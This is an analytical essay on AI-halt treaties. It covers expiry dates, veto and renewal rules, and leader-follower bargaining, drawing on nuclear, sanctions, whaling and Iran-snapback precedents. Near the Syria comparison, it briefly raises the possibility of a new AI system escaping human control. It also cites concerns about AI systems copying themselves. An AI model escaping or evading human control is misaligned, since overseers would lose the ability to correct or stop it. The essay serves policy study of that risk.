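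The other worry is that an end date makes lobbying easier, because everyone with an interest in the decision knows when to press governments and can save their effort for that moment. Finke mentions this only briefly, but it could be serious for AI, where a few very rich companies would gain a great deal from a lapse. Opponents of a permanent halt would also lobby, but they would have to persuade governments to act, whereas opponents of a renewal could succeed by delaying a decision.

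Finke rates a fixed time limit low on accuracy, meaning how well the end of the halt matches a real reduction in risk, and ranks accuracy as the most important quality. The new organisation's conditions are supposed to provide that accuracy. But if the parties reject those conditions and cannot agree on an extension, the halt ends on the fixed date, whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Finke doesn't say what would happen if the parties were still divided after the extra two years.

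### Plan A and the fear of collapse

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, tells a year-by-year story of what it thinks governments should do in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release in July. Because it is a story, it has no treaty text. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In the scenario, the two governments first stop all new AI training. When they let it resume, companies have to open their research to inspection, and the governments jointly set a ceiling on how capable AI may be. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten that they would raise the ceiling at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those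 systems to work on safety.

Plan A has no expiry date, but it is meant to finish its work before it falls apart. *AI 2040*, as quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, warns that "treaties can't last forever" and gives the example of the START treaties on nuclear arms, which fell apart after thirty years. It argues that even a well-run complete stop would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that the race would then restart in worse conditions. Alexander says inspectors might miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, which a government could use for a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

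The START treaties are weak evidence for this because they had expiry dates. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles are better evidence, because both were of unlimited duration and ended after about thirty years when the United States withdrew. The NPT has lasted 56 years, but it can survive the loss of a member. A halt that depends on both the United States and China would be more like the two missile treaties, however many other states joined. These cases give reason to doubt that a halt would be permanent, but they do not show that it would collapse within ten years. That prediction depends on a judgement that states would be much more tempted to leave an AI halt than they were to leave the missile treaties.

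Plan A is also designed to make leaving unattractive. In the scenario, China puts its new data centres in Canada and the United States puts its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could easily reach them. If the deal broke down, each government would destroy its own computers to keep the other from seizing them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* also describes American chips that keep working only if China sends them encrypted "continue" messages. Either government could end the deal, but it would probably lose most of its AI computing. This loss matters because data centre construction continues under Plan A, and Forethought warns that if the data centres survived a breakdown, AI could advance much faster than it would have without the deal.

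### Who decides under Plan A?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor and destroy computing but includes almost nothing about how they would settle disagreements. Its main example is a dispute in the scenario that begins in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to the United States. More generally, governments in the scenario ban whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

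The reviewer argues that agreements normally exist to limit this sort of bargaining, and that governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without rules for resolving disputes. The reviewer also suspects the gap is deliberate, because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well. The author offered to adopt a better system if anyone proposed one, but argued that open research and the threat to computing would significantly improve on the present situation even without such a system.

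The reviewer answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign. In a nuclear standoff, radar can show that missiles are in the air, but the warning of dangerous AI might be a disputed judgement by experts. A government might also destroy its rival's computing for an unrelated reason, for example because its own economy depended less on AI.

The author's reply shows that Plan A could be better than no agreement but does not answer the objection about signing. The missing rules also leave it unclear what happens if the two governments do not agree. The joint ceiling presumably stays where it is until both governments raise it, while a new training method seems to remain legal until they agree to ban it. In the 2031 example, the American government therefore needs China's consent to stop the research.

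### A halt that starts on a condition

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, would let AI development continue at first. Developers working above a set level of computing power would face audits, and an international network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Disagreement among the institutes would therefore tend to let development continue, whereas disagreement in the Executive Council would keep the halt in force under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

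### The terms compared

| Proposal | Duration | Default outcome | Decision rule | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: the agreement | Unlimited | The halt continues | The United States and China must both agree to change it | 12 months' notice; the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment |
| Scher and colleagues: emergency changes to limits | 30 days | The change lapses | The United States and China must both approve keeping it | None separate from the agreement |
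| Finke | 5 years, with 2 more by agreement | The halt lapses | Apparently all parties, or a smaller group named in advance | 4 months' notice, after extraordinary events |
| AI Futures Project: Plan A | No fixed term; aims to finish around 2040 | Unclear; the ceiling presumably stays, but new methods seem to be legal until banned | Bargaining between governments | Either government can leave but would probably lose most of its AI computing |

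## Would a lapsing AI halt give leverage to a single state?

A halt that lapses unless every party renews it would probably give leverage to whichever of the two leading AI powers feared a resumed race less. No AI halt has existed, so this is an inference from the bargaining model and older agreements. The values in the examples below are assumptions.

The United States leads in AI, followed by China. Under Finke's terms, a halt would lapse after five years unless the parties agreed otherwise. The United States and China would each have a veto in practice, because neither would hold back for long while the other raced ahead. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

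Neither state has a good substitute for a halt, but the United States, as the leader, has a partial one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends that if talks with China fail, the United States should develop AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, and try to slow China down. The United States could do the same after a lapse, but China could not, because it has no lead that would let it slow down without losing. It is harder to judge which state would lose more from a lapse, since each would weigh a shared danger against its own chance of winning.

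### A leader and a follower

Suppose that renewing the halt is worth 3 to the leader and 8 to the follower. Both fear losing control of AI, but the leader expects to win a resumed race, so it would lose less from a lapse. If they split the total of 11 equally, each ends up with 5.5, so the follower gives the leader concessions worth 2.5. These might include admitting more inspectors or giving way in a trade dispute.

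If both states fear the race equally and each values renewal at 10, neither can charge the other anything.

Sharing the same fear is not enough to produce that result, however. Suppose a resumed race has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe that costs each state *C*. If there is no catastrophe, the leader gains *G* by winning and the follower loses *G*. Renewal is then worth

*pC* − (1 − *p*)*G* to the leader and *pC* + (1 − *p*)*G* to the follower.

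The follower pays half the difference between the two values, and that half equals (1 − *p*)*G*. The harm from the catastrophe cancels out because it adds the same amount to both values. Shared fear of the catastrophe lowers the payment only because both states think it less likely that anyone will survive to benefit from winning.

When *C* is 11 and *G* is 5, a 50 percent chance of catastrophe gives the original values of 3 and 8. The table shows what happens when the two governments' beliefs change.

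| Leader's estimate of *p* | Follower's estimate of *p* | Renewal is worth to the leader | Renewal is worth to the follower | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3 | 8 | Follower pays 2.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 9.4 | 10.4 | Follower pays 0.5 |
| 10% | 10% | −3.4 | 5.6 | Follower pays 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | −3.4 | 10.4 | Follower pays 6.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 9.4 | 5.6 | Leader pays 1.9 |

In the last row, the follower receives a payment despite being behind, because it is much less worried than the leader. As the expiry date approached, each government would therefore have a reason to sound less worried about AI than it was. That could also do harm at home, since a government that plays down a danger abroad has trouble preparing its own public for it.

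### If the follower catches up in secret

Suppose the follower secretly catches up with the leader, and both still put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent. Neither can expect to win the race, so renewal is worth 5.5 to each and the payment should be zero. But the leader still believes renewal is worth 3 to itself and 8 to the follower, so it asks for 2.5. The follower can pay, which leaves it with 3, or reveal its progress and pay nothing. If the follower has secretly overtaken the leader, renewal is worth 3 to the follower and 8 to the leader. By revealing this, the follower could collect 2.5 instead of paying 2.5.

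Revealing the truth is risky if the follower caught up by breaking the agreement, because the leader might impose sanctions or restart its own programme. The follower may prefer to keep quiet and resist the leader's demands. But if the leader presses hard, the halt could lapse even though both governments want to keep it. A follower that was really behind would accept a demand for 4, since it values renewal at 8, but one that was secretly ahead would refuse.

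The leader's position can weaken if it merely suspects that the follower has caught up. If the leader thinks the follower is equally likely to be behind or level, renewal is worth an average of 4.25 to the leader and 6.75 to the follower, and splitting the gains equally means the follower pays 1.25. A follower that has not caught up at all can therefore save half the original payment by making the leader doubt its lead.

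The follower could catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or through theft. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers' growing use of distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that distillation, stolen models or copied research secrets could erase much or all of the American lead overnight. Theft would not give China more chips, though, so the leader might still expect to win a long race. In that case, the payment would shrink but not disappear.

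### What determines the real values

The latest estimates put the American lead at about six to nine months. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, said it was about six, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November Dan Wang put it at six to nine in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The research group Epoch AI, which rates models on a single index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that an American model had first exceeded the Epoch AI score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released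 on 23 October, six months earlier, on 23 April.

The gap may be widening. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) also gives a possible gap of up to nine months.

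China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. This need not contradict the other estimates, because several months of progress may add only a few points on tests that the best models have nearly solved.

A country's AI lead when a halt is signed is a poor guide to its lead when the halt expires. On the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Under a limit on training, the leader's models would improve slowly while the follower's caught up, so a seven-month lead could easily disappear within five years. The halt would then reduce the leader's leverage before the first renewal. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*,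 Friedman objects that Plan A appeals to Beijing by giving Chinese companies time to catch up, which is also one of the concessions Washington is least likely to accept.

The leader's advantage in computing would probably last longer. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and Wang at about seven to one. One leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if the two companies' AI were equally capable. If a halt restricted training but let companies keep running their existing models, they would have a commercial reason to maintain their chips, and could use them for training again after a lapse. The United States might therefore still expect to win a race that began with equally capable models.

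How quickly each state could restart also matters. Finke based the four-month notice period on the fastest data centre construction so far, but the fastest planned construction of a site drawing a gigawatt of power would take twelve months. These times are similar to the current American lead. A state that had to build data centres before it could train might therefore fall behind one that had them ready, by a further gap about as long as that lead.

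Beliefs about catastrophe are the hardest of these facts to measure, and they may change when a new government takes office. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' September summit. But the people advising governments disagree widely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, believes it is possible to build AI safely and that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. Friedman thinks Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international arrangement that exposed their research. A government that thinks this way would value renewal less than its fear of AI suggests.

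### Preparing for the expiry date

A state can improve its bargaining position before a renewal by making a lapse less harmful to itself. Suppose the leader builds data centres and stockpiles chips, which improves its outcome after a lapse by 2 and worsens the follower's by 1. Renewal is then worth 1 to the leader and 9 to the follower, and the follower's payment to the leader rises from 2.5 to 4. If the preparations cost 1, the leader gains 0.5 overall without restarting the race.

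The follower can do the same. If it improves its own outcome from a lapse by 2 and worsens the leader's by 1, renewal is worth 2 to the leader and 7 to the follower. The payment returns to 2.5, so each state has spent 1 and gained nothing. The total value of renewal has fallen from 11 to 9. After six rounds of this it would be below zero, and the halt would lapse because the two states together would gain more from ending it than from renewing it.

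Preparation could also make a government value renewal more, if it understood that large stocks of idle chips might make a resumed race faster and more dangerous. Whether preparation makes a lapse more likely depends on whether governments pay more attention to their own readiness or to this shared danger, and they may well focus on their readiness.

A halt can lapse because states expect it to, even if none of them attempts extortion. Suppose a state loses 1 by preparing, but preparing spares it a loss of 4 if the halt ends. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a lapse is above 25 percent. According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance of its agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48 percent. A government that believed a similar figure for an expiring halt would start to prepare, and its rival would take the new data centres as evidence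 that it meant to race. Both might be building data centres for ordinary commercial use, but from outside this looks much the same as preparing to race.

A state that expects the halt to lapse also gains by restarting training slightly early. If it thinks its rival will restart a month before the expiry date, it has a reason to restart two months before. The halt could then fail well before it was due to end, particularly if monitoring was slow to detect a new training run.

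The naval treaty of 1922 shows that states can prepare without formally breaking an agreement. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons but did not forbid designing larger ones. Japanese naval architects began work on the *Yamato* in 1934, two years before the treaty ended, and the finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons. An AI halt that limited only large training runs would leave similar room for preparation. When Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks in November 2026 but continued its other research, Lifland and colleagues estimated that this postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. That estimate covers one short delay at one company, but it suggests that a state could make much of its progress through research while obeying a limit on training. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave less room, because it also bans such research.

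### Who could block what

The effect of an expiry date depends on the voting rule. The table compares three rules for ending a halt, assuming that parties obey the result.

| Rule | Every party must agree | A majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| The halt lapses unless renewed | Any party can end it by refusing to renew | No single party can end it, but a bloc that denies the others a majority can |
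| The halt continues unless ended | Any party can keep it in force | No single party can keep it in force, and a majority can end it against the others' wishes |
| The halt continues, with a right to withdraw | Any party can leave, and any remaining party can keep it in force for the rest | Any party can leave, and a majority can end it for everyone |

If only the United States and China are parties, a majority means both of them, so the two columns are the same. They differ in a larger group such as Finke's, with NATO's 32 members and China, where 17 votes would be a majority. With only one vote, China could neither block a renewal nor force one, so it would have little reason to accept majority voting in a group made up almost entirely of American allies.

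A majority vote could not, in practice, hold the United States or China to a halt. If 17 states renewed the halt against American wishes, the United States would be legally bound but could break the agreement or leave, and China would then have little reason to stay. Majority voting would therefore remove the veto from smaller states but leave the two largest with an effective one.

Unanimous renewal would give smaller states leverage. If the example includes a third party for which renewal is worth only 1, the total value is 12, and an equal split leaves each state with 4. The follower therefore transfers 3 to the third party and 1 to the leader. NATO requires unanimity to admit new members, and Turkey held up Sweden's entry for twenty months. Turkey ratified it in January 2024, days before the United States approved the sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey.

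The two main powers could usually defeat such a demand by signing a new halt without the third state, but this would be difficult if that state controlled something they needed. Friedman lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the governments with leverage of their own. The Netherlands, a NATO member, is home to the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a halt that excluded it would have a large gap.

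### Withdrawal as a rival threat

One objection is that the United States or China would not need an expiry date to gain leverage. Either could threaten to withdraw, and a halt between the two would collapse if one left. A state can also make this threat whenever its rival is most vulnerable, whereas an expiry date is fixed in advance. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that such a threat can win concessions.

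The main difference between withdrawing from a halt and letting it lapse is the penalty for leaving. Suppose withdrawal would bring sanctions, public blame and the loss of some chips, which together would leave the leader worse off by 4. Staying in the halt is then worth 7 to the leader instead of 3, while it is still worth 8 to the follower, so the payment the leader can demand falls from 2.5 to 0.5. A lapse would bring no such penalty, because the leader would have broken no promise and would not have to justify itself. On these assumptions, an expiry date raises the payment the leader can demand by half the withdrawal penalty.

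That addition could be small for a great power. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush said publicly that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and hostile states. Leaving Finke's halt would take only four months' notice, so an expiry date would add little to the leverage Washington or Beijing already had. A state that left under the terms of Scher and colleagues would lose its large chip clusters, so an expiry date would add much more.

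A halt with no withdrawal clause would not entirely remove the threat of withdrawal. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave in rare cases if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests that this might apply if a country outside the halt gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the halt's members. But if the treaty had discussed outsiders from the start, members would struggle to call such progress unforeseen, so their right to leave would be open to dispute.

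The objection therefore holds for the two largest powers if they could leave with few consequences. It doesn't hold for smaller parties, because the halt would stay in force for everyone else if one of them left, but under a unanimity rule it could end if one of them refused to renew.

### A threat that endangers both sides

A state that lets a halt lapse also exposes itself to the danger. Wagman observes that neither Washington nor Beijing benefits from losing control of AI systems that can copy themselves or build their own successors. In the original example, the leader would lose 3 if the halt lapsed, so the follower could refuse to pay and wait for the leader to back down.

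New START supports this objection. The Trump administration threatened to let the treaty lapse unless Russia met its demands, but Russia waited, and the next president dropped them. A follower in an AI halt might reasonably expect to outlast a similar threat, especially if an election was near.

But the leader can let talks run late and the risk of a lapse grow, without convincing anyone that it would deliberately choose one. A 10 percent chance of a lapse is an expected loss of 0.8 for the follower and 0.3 for the leader, so the follower should be willing to concede up to 0.8 to remove that risk. Small demands are therefore more believable than large ones. Preparing for the expiry date also helps, because expensive, visible preparations are better evidence of the leader's willingness to accept a lapse than a speech is.

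A lapse might also change little at first, since two governments could keep to an expired AI halt for a time, as WTO members did with their lapsed moratorium on digital customs duties. A refusal to renew would then be less frightening, so a state could threaten it more easily but would gain less from the threat.

Friedman argues that a common danger does not settle who should have more power. This is consistent with the formula above, in which shared fear left the difference between the two states mostly unchanged. Mutual danger probably rules out very large demands, but a state could still make demands that the other side would rather accept than face another month of uncertainty.

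### Problems with a permanent halt

Removing the expiry date also has a drawback, because states may refuse to sign a permanent halt. Switzerland and Italy resisted a permanent NPT in the 1960s, and states would face even more uncertainty with AI, because nobody knows how large its benefits will be or when it will be safe to develop further. Wagman thinks it more realistic to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a pause than to negotiate a permanent speed limit. If states will only agree to a halt that expires, it may be worth accepting the leverage that an expiry date creates.

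But a state might also refuse a halt that expires after five years if it expected to have lost its lead and to face a prepared rival by then. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop AI progress and resume it later in a worse position. This concern applies mainly to the leader, since the follower would use the five years to catch up.

A permanent halt could also let one state block a safe resumption. Suppose researchers solve the safety problem, and ending the halt would gain the leader 12 but lose the follower 2, because it would fall behind again. If both must agree, the follower, which wants to keep the halt, now holds the reverse veto, and the leader has to pay it 7. If the leader could instead withdraw at a loss of 4, it would have to pay only 2 for the follower's agreement.

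Finke identifies a less obvious version of the same problem. Some proposals would end a halt only once governments had created a joint global AI project. If the conditions required a particular state to take part, that state could keep everyone else under the halt by refusing to join.

This objection is sound, but a halt that lasts too long is easier to correct than one that lapses too early. A long halt delays medicines and economic growth, and people may die who would otherwise have lived, but governments can still end it later. If a halt lapses too early and the fears behind it are justified, they may have no later opportunity to correct the mistake. How much someone worries about a lapse compared with a blocked resumption will depend on how likely they think catastrophe is.

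### Comparison with Syria and 1995

If renewal had to be unanimous, either AI power could end an expiring halt alone, as Russia ended the Syrian aid mandate. A state that wanted a halt to end might also consent to each renewal only in exchange for a narrower measure, as Russia did. It could ask for a higher limit on training one year and fewer inspections the next, until the halt restricted very little.

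The comparison with the Syrian case is weaker in terms of what each side would lose, because the United States and China would both have to live with a resumed AI race. Neither could be as indifferent to a lapse as Russia was. The two cases would be most alike if one government did not believe that a resumed race would be dangerous.

When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came up for extension in 1995, non-aligned states found it hard to threaten to let it lapse because they shared the danger that would follow. A state that was behind in AI and feared a renewed race would find it just as hard to threaten to let a halt lapse. The NPT vote was quite different, however, since no single state could block the extension.

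In 1995, the United States was the strongest state, and it used its influence to get the NPT renewed. In the leader-follower example, the strongest state needs renewal least and is the one that collects concessions. The NPT let the United States keep its arsenal, whereas a limit on training would restrict the leader most and gradually remove its advantage.

Neither precedent is much help in predicting what would happen after an AI halt lapsed. The Security Council restored the Syria mandate within two days in 2020 and 2022. Governments could probably also restore an AI halt after a two-day lapse, because nobody trains a frontier model in that time. After six months, the usual interval between Moonshot's major releases, developers in both countries might have more capable models. To delete a model, governments would have to find every copy, and they could not make researchers forget a better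 training method. A restored halt would start from a more dangerous level, and if one of the new systems had already escaped human control, an agreement between governments might no longer be able to stop it.

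## Which rules weaken the leverage of a single state?

A single state's power to block a renewal depends on the voting rule and on what happens if the parties don't agree to renew, and negotiators can change both. Governments have done so for Russian money held in Europe, Arctic fishing, commercial whaling and sanctions on Iran, each time taking leverage from one state and giving some to another.

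### Changing who must consent

For most of the war in Ukraine, the European Union had to renew its sanctions on Russia every six months with the consent of all 27 members. Meduza (2025) reported in February that Hungary's government, which was on better terms with Moscow than most, had repeatedly threatened a veto and demanded concessions on various issues, but had eventually supported every extension.

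The next month Hungary held up the renewal of asset freezes and travel bans on more than 2,400 people and organisations until less than 48 hours before they expired, according to Euronews (2025). It had first asked the EU to remove eight or nine names (reports differ). In return for the renewal, it got three removed, according to TVP World: a businessman, the Russian sports minister and the sister of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that another businessman also came off the list, but that diplomats attributed this to a weak legal case.

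The sanctions had frozen about 210 billion euros of the Russian central bank's reserves in the EU, and a single state's refusal to renew them would have released the money. An early draft of an American-backed peace plan also included unfreezing it, according to NV's *EU tightens grip on frozen Russian assets, bypassing Hungary* (2025).

On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU, where the members' governments vote, moved the freeze to Article 122 of one of the EU's founding treaties. This article covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The move passed even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

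The new freeze has no end date. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), it is to end once Russia has stopped the war, paid enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must review the freeze by 31 December 2026 and every year after that. The Council can wind it down only if the Commission proposes it.

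After the change, Hungary can no longer end the freeze alone, and the Commission has a good deal of control over when it ends. Any four governments that represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population also gained leverage, because together they can block a decision to release the money.

*From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the move was illegal because the freeze is mainly foreign policy, which normally requires unanimity. The argument has some force, since the EU had renewed the same freeze under its foreign-policy rules for almost four years. Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025), an analysis for the Swedish research institute SIEPS, warns that states which strongly opposed the move may block other decisions that still need their consent. A state that loses its veto on one issue can still use linkage to retaliate on others.

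Majority renewal could suit the smaller members of an AI halt, but it worked on Hungary partly because Hungary could have escaped the freeze only by leaving the EU and losing access to its market and subsidies. The United States and China would give up nothing comparable by leaving a halt, unless the exit terms were very harsh. The EU also had a second legal basis available in a treaty that Hungary had ratified years before. A halt that began with unanimous renewal could probably switch to majority renewal only if the states about to lose their vetoes agreed, so its drafters would need to settle the voting rule at the start.

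### Changing the default

Ten parties, including the United States, Russia, China and the EU, have agreed not to begin commercial fishing in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean until they know enough to manage it. The agreement took effect in June 2021 for 16 years. After that it renews automatically for five years at a time, unless a party objects at the last meeting before expiry or in writing at least six months before expiry. A party can also withdraw at any time on six months' notice.

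Under tacit renewal, every party still has a veto, because one objection ends the agreement for all ten. But the agreement can no longer lapse through neglect or domestic deadlock, and the other parties have half a year to change an objector's mind.

The ban has held so far, but that proves little because ice still covers much of the area, nobody had fished there commercially before the ban, and the first date for objecting is a decade away.

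For an AI halt, tacit renewal would help most with domestic politics. If each renewal counted as a new treaty, an American president who wanted the halt to continue might need 67 votes in the Senate, so 34 senators could end it. Tacit renewal would not require a vote, but it would do much less to stop a government that was willing to object openly. The six months' warning would also help both sides prepare to race, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took less than six months.

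The moratorium on commercial whaling stays in force without renewal. The International Whaling Commission adopted it in 1982, by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions, setting catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Its members promised to reconsider the limits by 1990. To change them, members need three-quarters of the votes cast, the same majority they needed to adopt the moratorium.

That threshold has kept the moratorium in place through several shifts in members' opinion. In 2006 the members voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but it stayed in force. In 2018 Japan proposed a return to limited commercial whaling and lost by 27 votes to 41. Japan would have needed 51 of those 68 votes, so any 18 opponents could have stopped it. The rule therefore gives leverage to a large minority. A single member can't demand much in return for its vote, because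 each side can usually seek another member's vote instead.

But the whaling convention also lets members avoid its limits. A government that objects to a new limit within a set period is not bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

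The moratorium survived all this. Norway and Japan together killed fewer than a thousand whales in 2024, compared with more than 10,000 a year worldwide around 1980, although depleted stocks and falling demand explain part of the decline. Norwegian whaling gives Australia no reason to start whaling, but a Chinese training run would give the United States a strong reason to resume its own training. An AI halt therefore could not allow either country to make objections of this kind.

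This history may also deter governments from agreeing to halt AI development. Some states voted for a pause that was due for review in 1990, and the resulting ban has lasted forty years. A government that expected to want development to resume would probably ask for an easier way to lift the halt.

### Giving the trigger to one party

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the deal were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any new sanctions.

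Security Council Resolution 2231 ended the earlier sanctions on Iran but let any state in the Iran nuclear deal notify the Council of what that state believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had thirty days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions came back automatically. Because any permanent member could veto that resolution, Britain, France and the United States could each restore the sanctions alone, and Russia and China could not stop them.

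Galbraith points out in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* that this inverts the reverse veto, since one member could end the sanctions relief by blocking its continuation. David Caron, who named the reverse veto, suggested in the 1990s that the Council's resolutions include special voting rules for ending them, and got a "quick and dismissive" reaction from a lawyer at one permanent member's mission. He wanted a large majority of the Council to hold this power, which would have strengthened the elected members, but the Iran resolution gave it to individual states, most of them permanent members.

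In her longer article, Galbraith breaks such a clause into three parts: who can invoke the trigger, what standard they must apply, and how long the measure takes to end. Drafters can adjust each one. A trigger that requires two permanent members and a specific finding is harder to abuse than one that any member can invoke at will. She expects a trigger to make a hesitant state more willing to agree, and to give that state more influence over how the others carry out the agreement. A trigger is also more flexible than an expiry date, since its holder can act whenever there is cause.

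Galbraith also thought that states would seldom use a trigger. Using one has political drawbacks, and threatening to use it is often more useful. The delay before a trigger takes effect can also cause trouble. If a trigger ended an authorisation to use force after sixty days, the states doing the fighting might step up their attacks to finish in time.

The first attempt failed. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 it notified the Council, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disputed its right to do so, almost nobody applied the sanctions it declared restored, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

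Britain, France and Germany made the second attempt on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above the agreed limit of 3.67 percent. The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran returned to talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran reached an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency on inspections in September, but the Europeans thought it fell short. On 19 September only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief, and nine voted against. A week later a Russian and Chinese draft that would have extended the whole arrangement for six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

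The timing had a lot to do with another clause, under which Resolution 2231, and the trigger with it, would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. Because the trigger worked only thirty days after notice, the Europeans had to give notice by the middle of September or lose the power for good. Iran needed only to keep talking until then. Without the expiry date, the three governments might well have kept the threat in reserve, as Galbraith's argument suggests. It is hard to hold back a trigger that is about to expire, because the threat will soon be gone whether or not it is used.

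Russia and China called the notification invalid. They argued that the Europeans had not properly followed the deal's dispute procedure, and had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. The Europeans replied that they had started the procedure in January 2020. Galbraith had foreseen such a dispute in 2015. The resolution requires only a state's belief, but she read this as a belief held in good faith, and thought other states could ignore a notification that plainly lacked it. In 2025 a lack of good faith was hard to show, given how much uranium Iran had enriched, though the argument about procedure was more open to debate. The EU and the United States applied the restored sanctions. Russia, China and Iran treated them as void, and on 18 October they declared that the resolution had expired.

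An AI halt could use the same device in its emergency rules. Under the thirty-day rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues, a tighter computing limit lapses unless the United States and China both approve it. Under a rule modeled on Resolution 2231, the tighter limit would stand unless both governments voted to remove it, so neither could weaken the halt by doing nothing.

A trigger could also make it easier to relax the halt. A government that feared a premature resumption might consent to a higher limit if it could restore the old one on its own. But the hold-up problem would remain. In the earlier example of a blocked resumption, the leader would still have to pay the follower 7, now in return for not using the trigger, and the follower could demand more later unless the payment also covered future use. Requiring evidence of a specific danger would limit such demands, provided the two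 governments agreed on who would judge it.

States might not accept a restored limit, and the Iranian precedent is most worrying on this point. Russia and China rejected the restored measures against Iran, but the measures still hurt Iran because most of the world's financial system follows American and European sanctions. If the United States declared a limit restored and China called the declaration void, the halt would no longer work between the only two states whose participation is essential. The thirty-day delay would also encourage developers to finish their largest training runs before the limit came back.

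### Longer terms and extra time

The rest of the EU's sanctions still need unanimity, but they no longer come up for renewal every six months. In June 2026, after a change of government in Hungary, the EU for the first time renewed its economic sanctions for twelve months, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Krieg gegen die Ukraine*.

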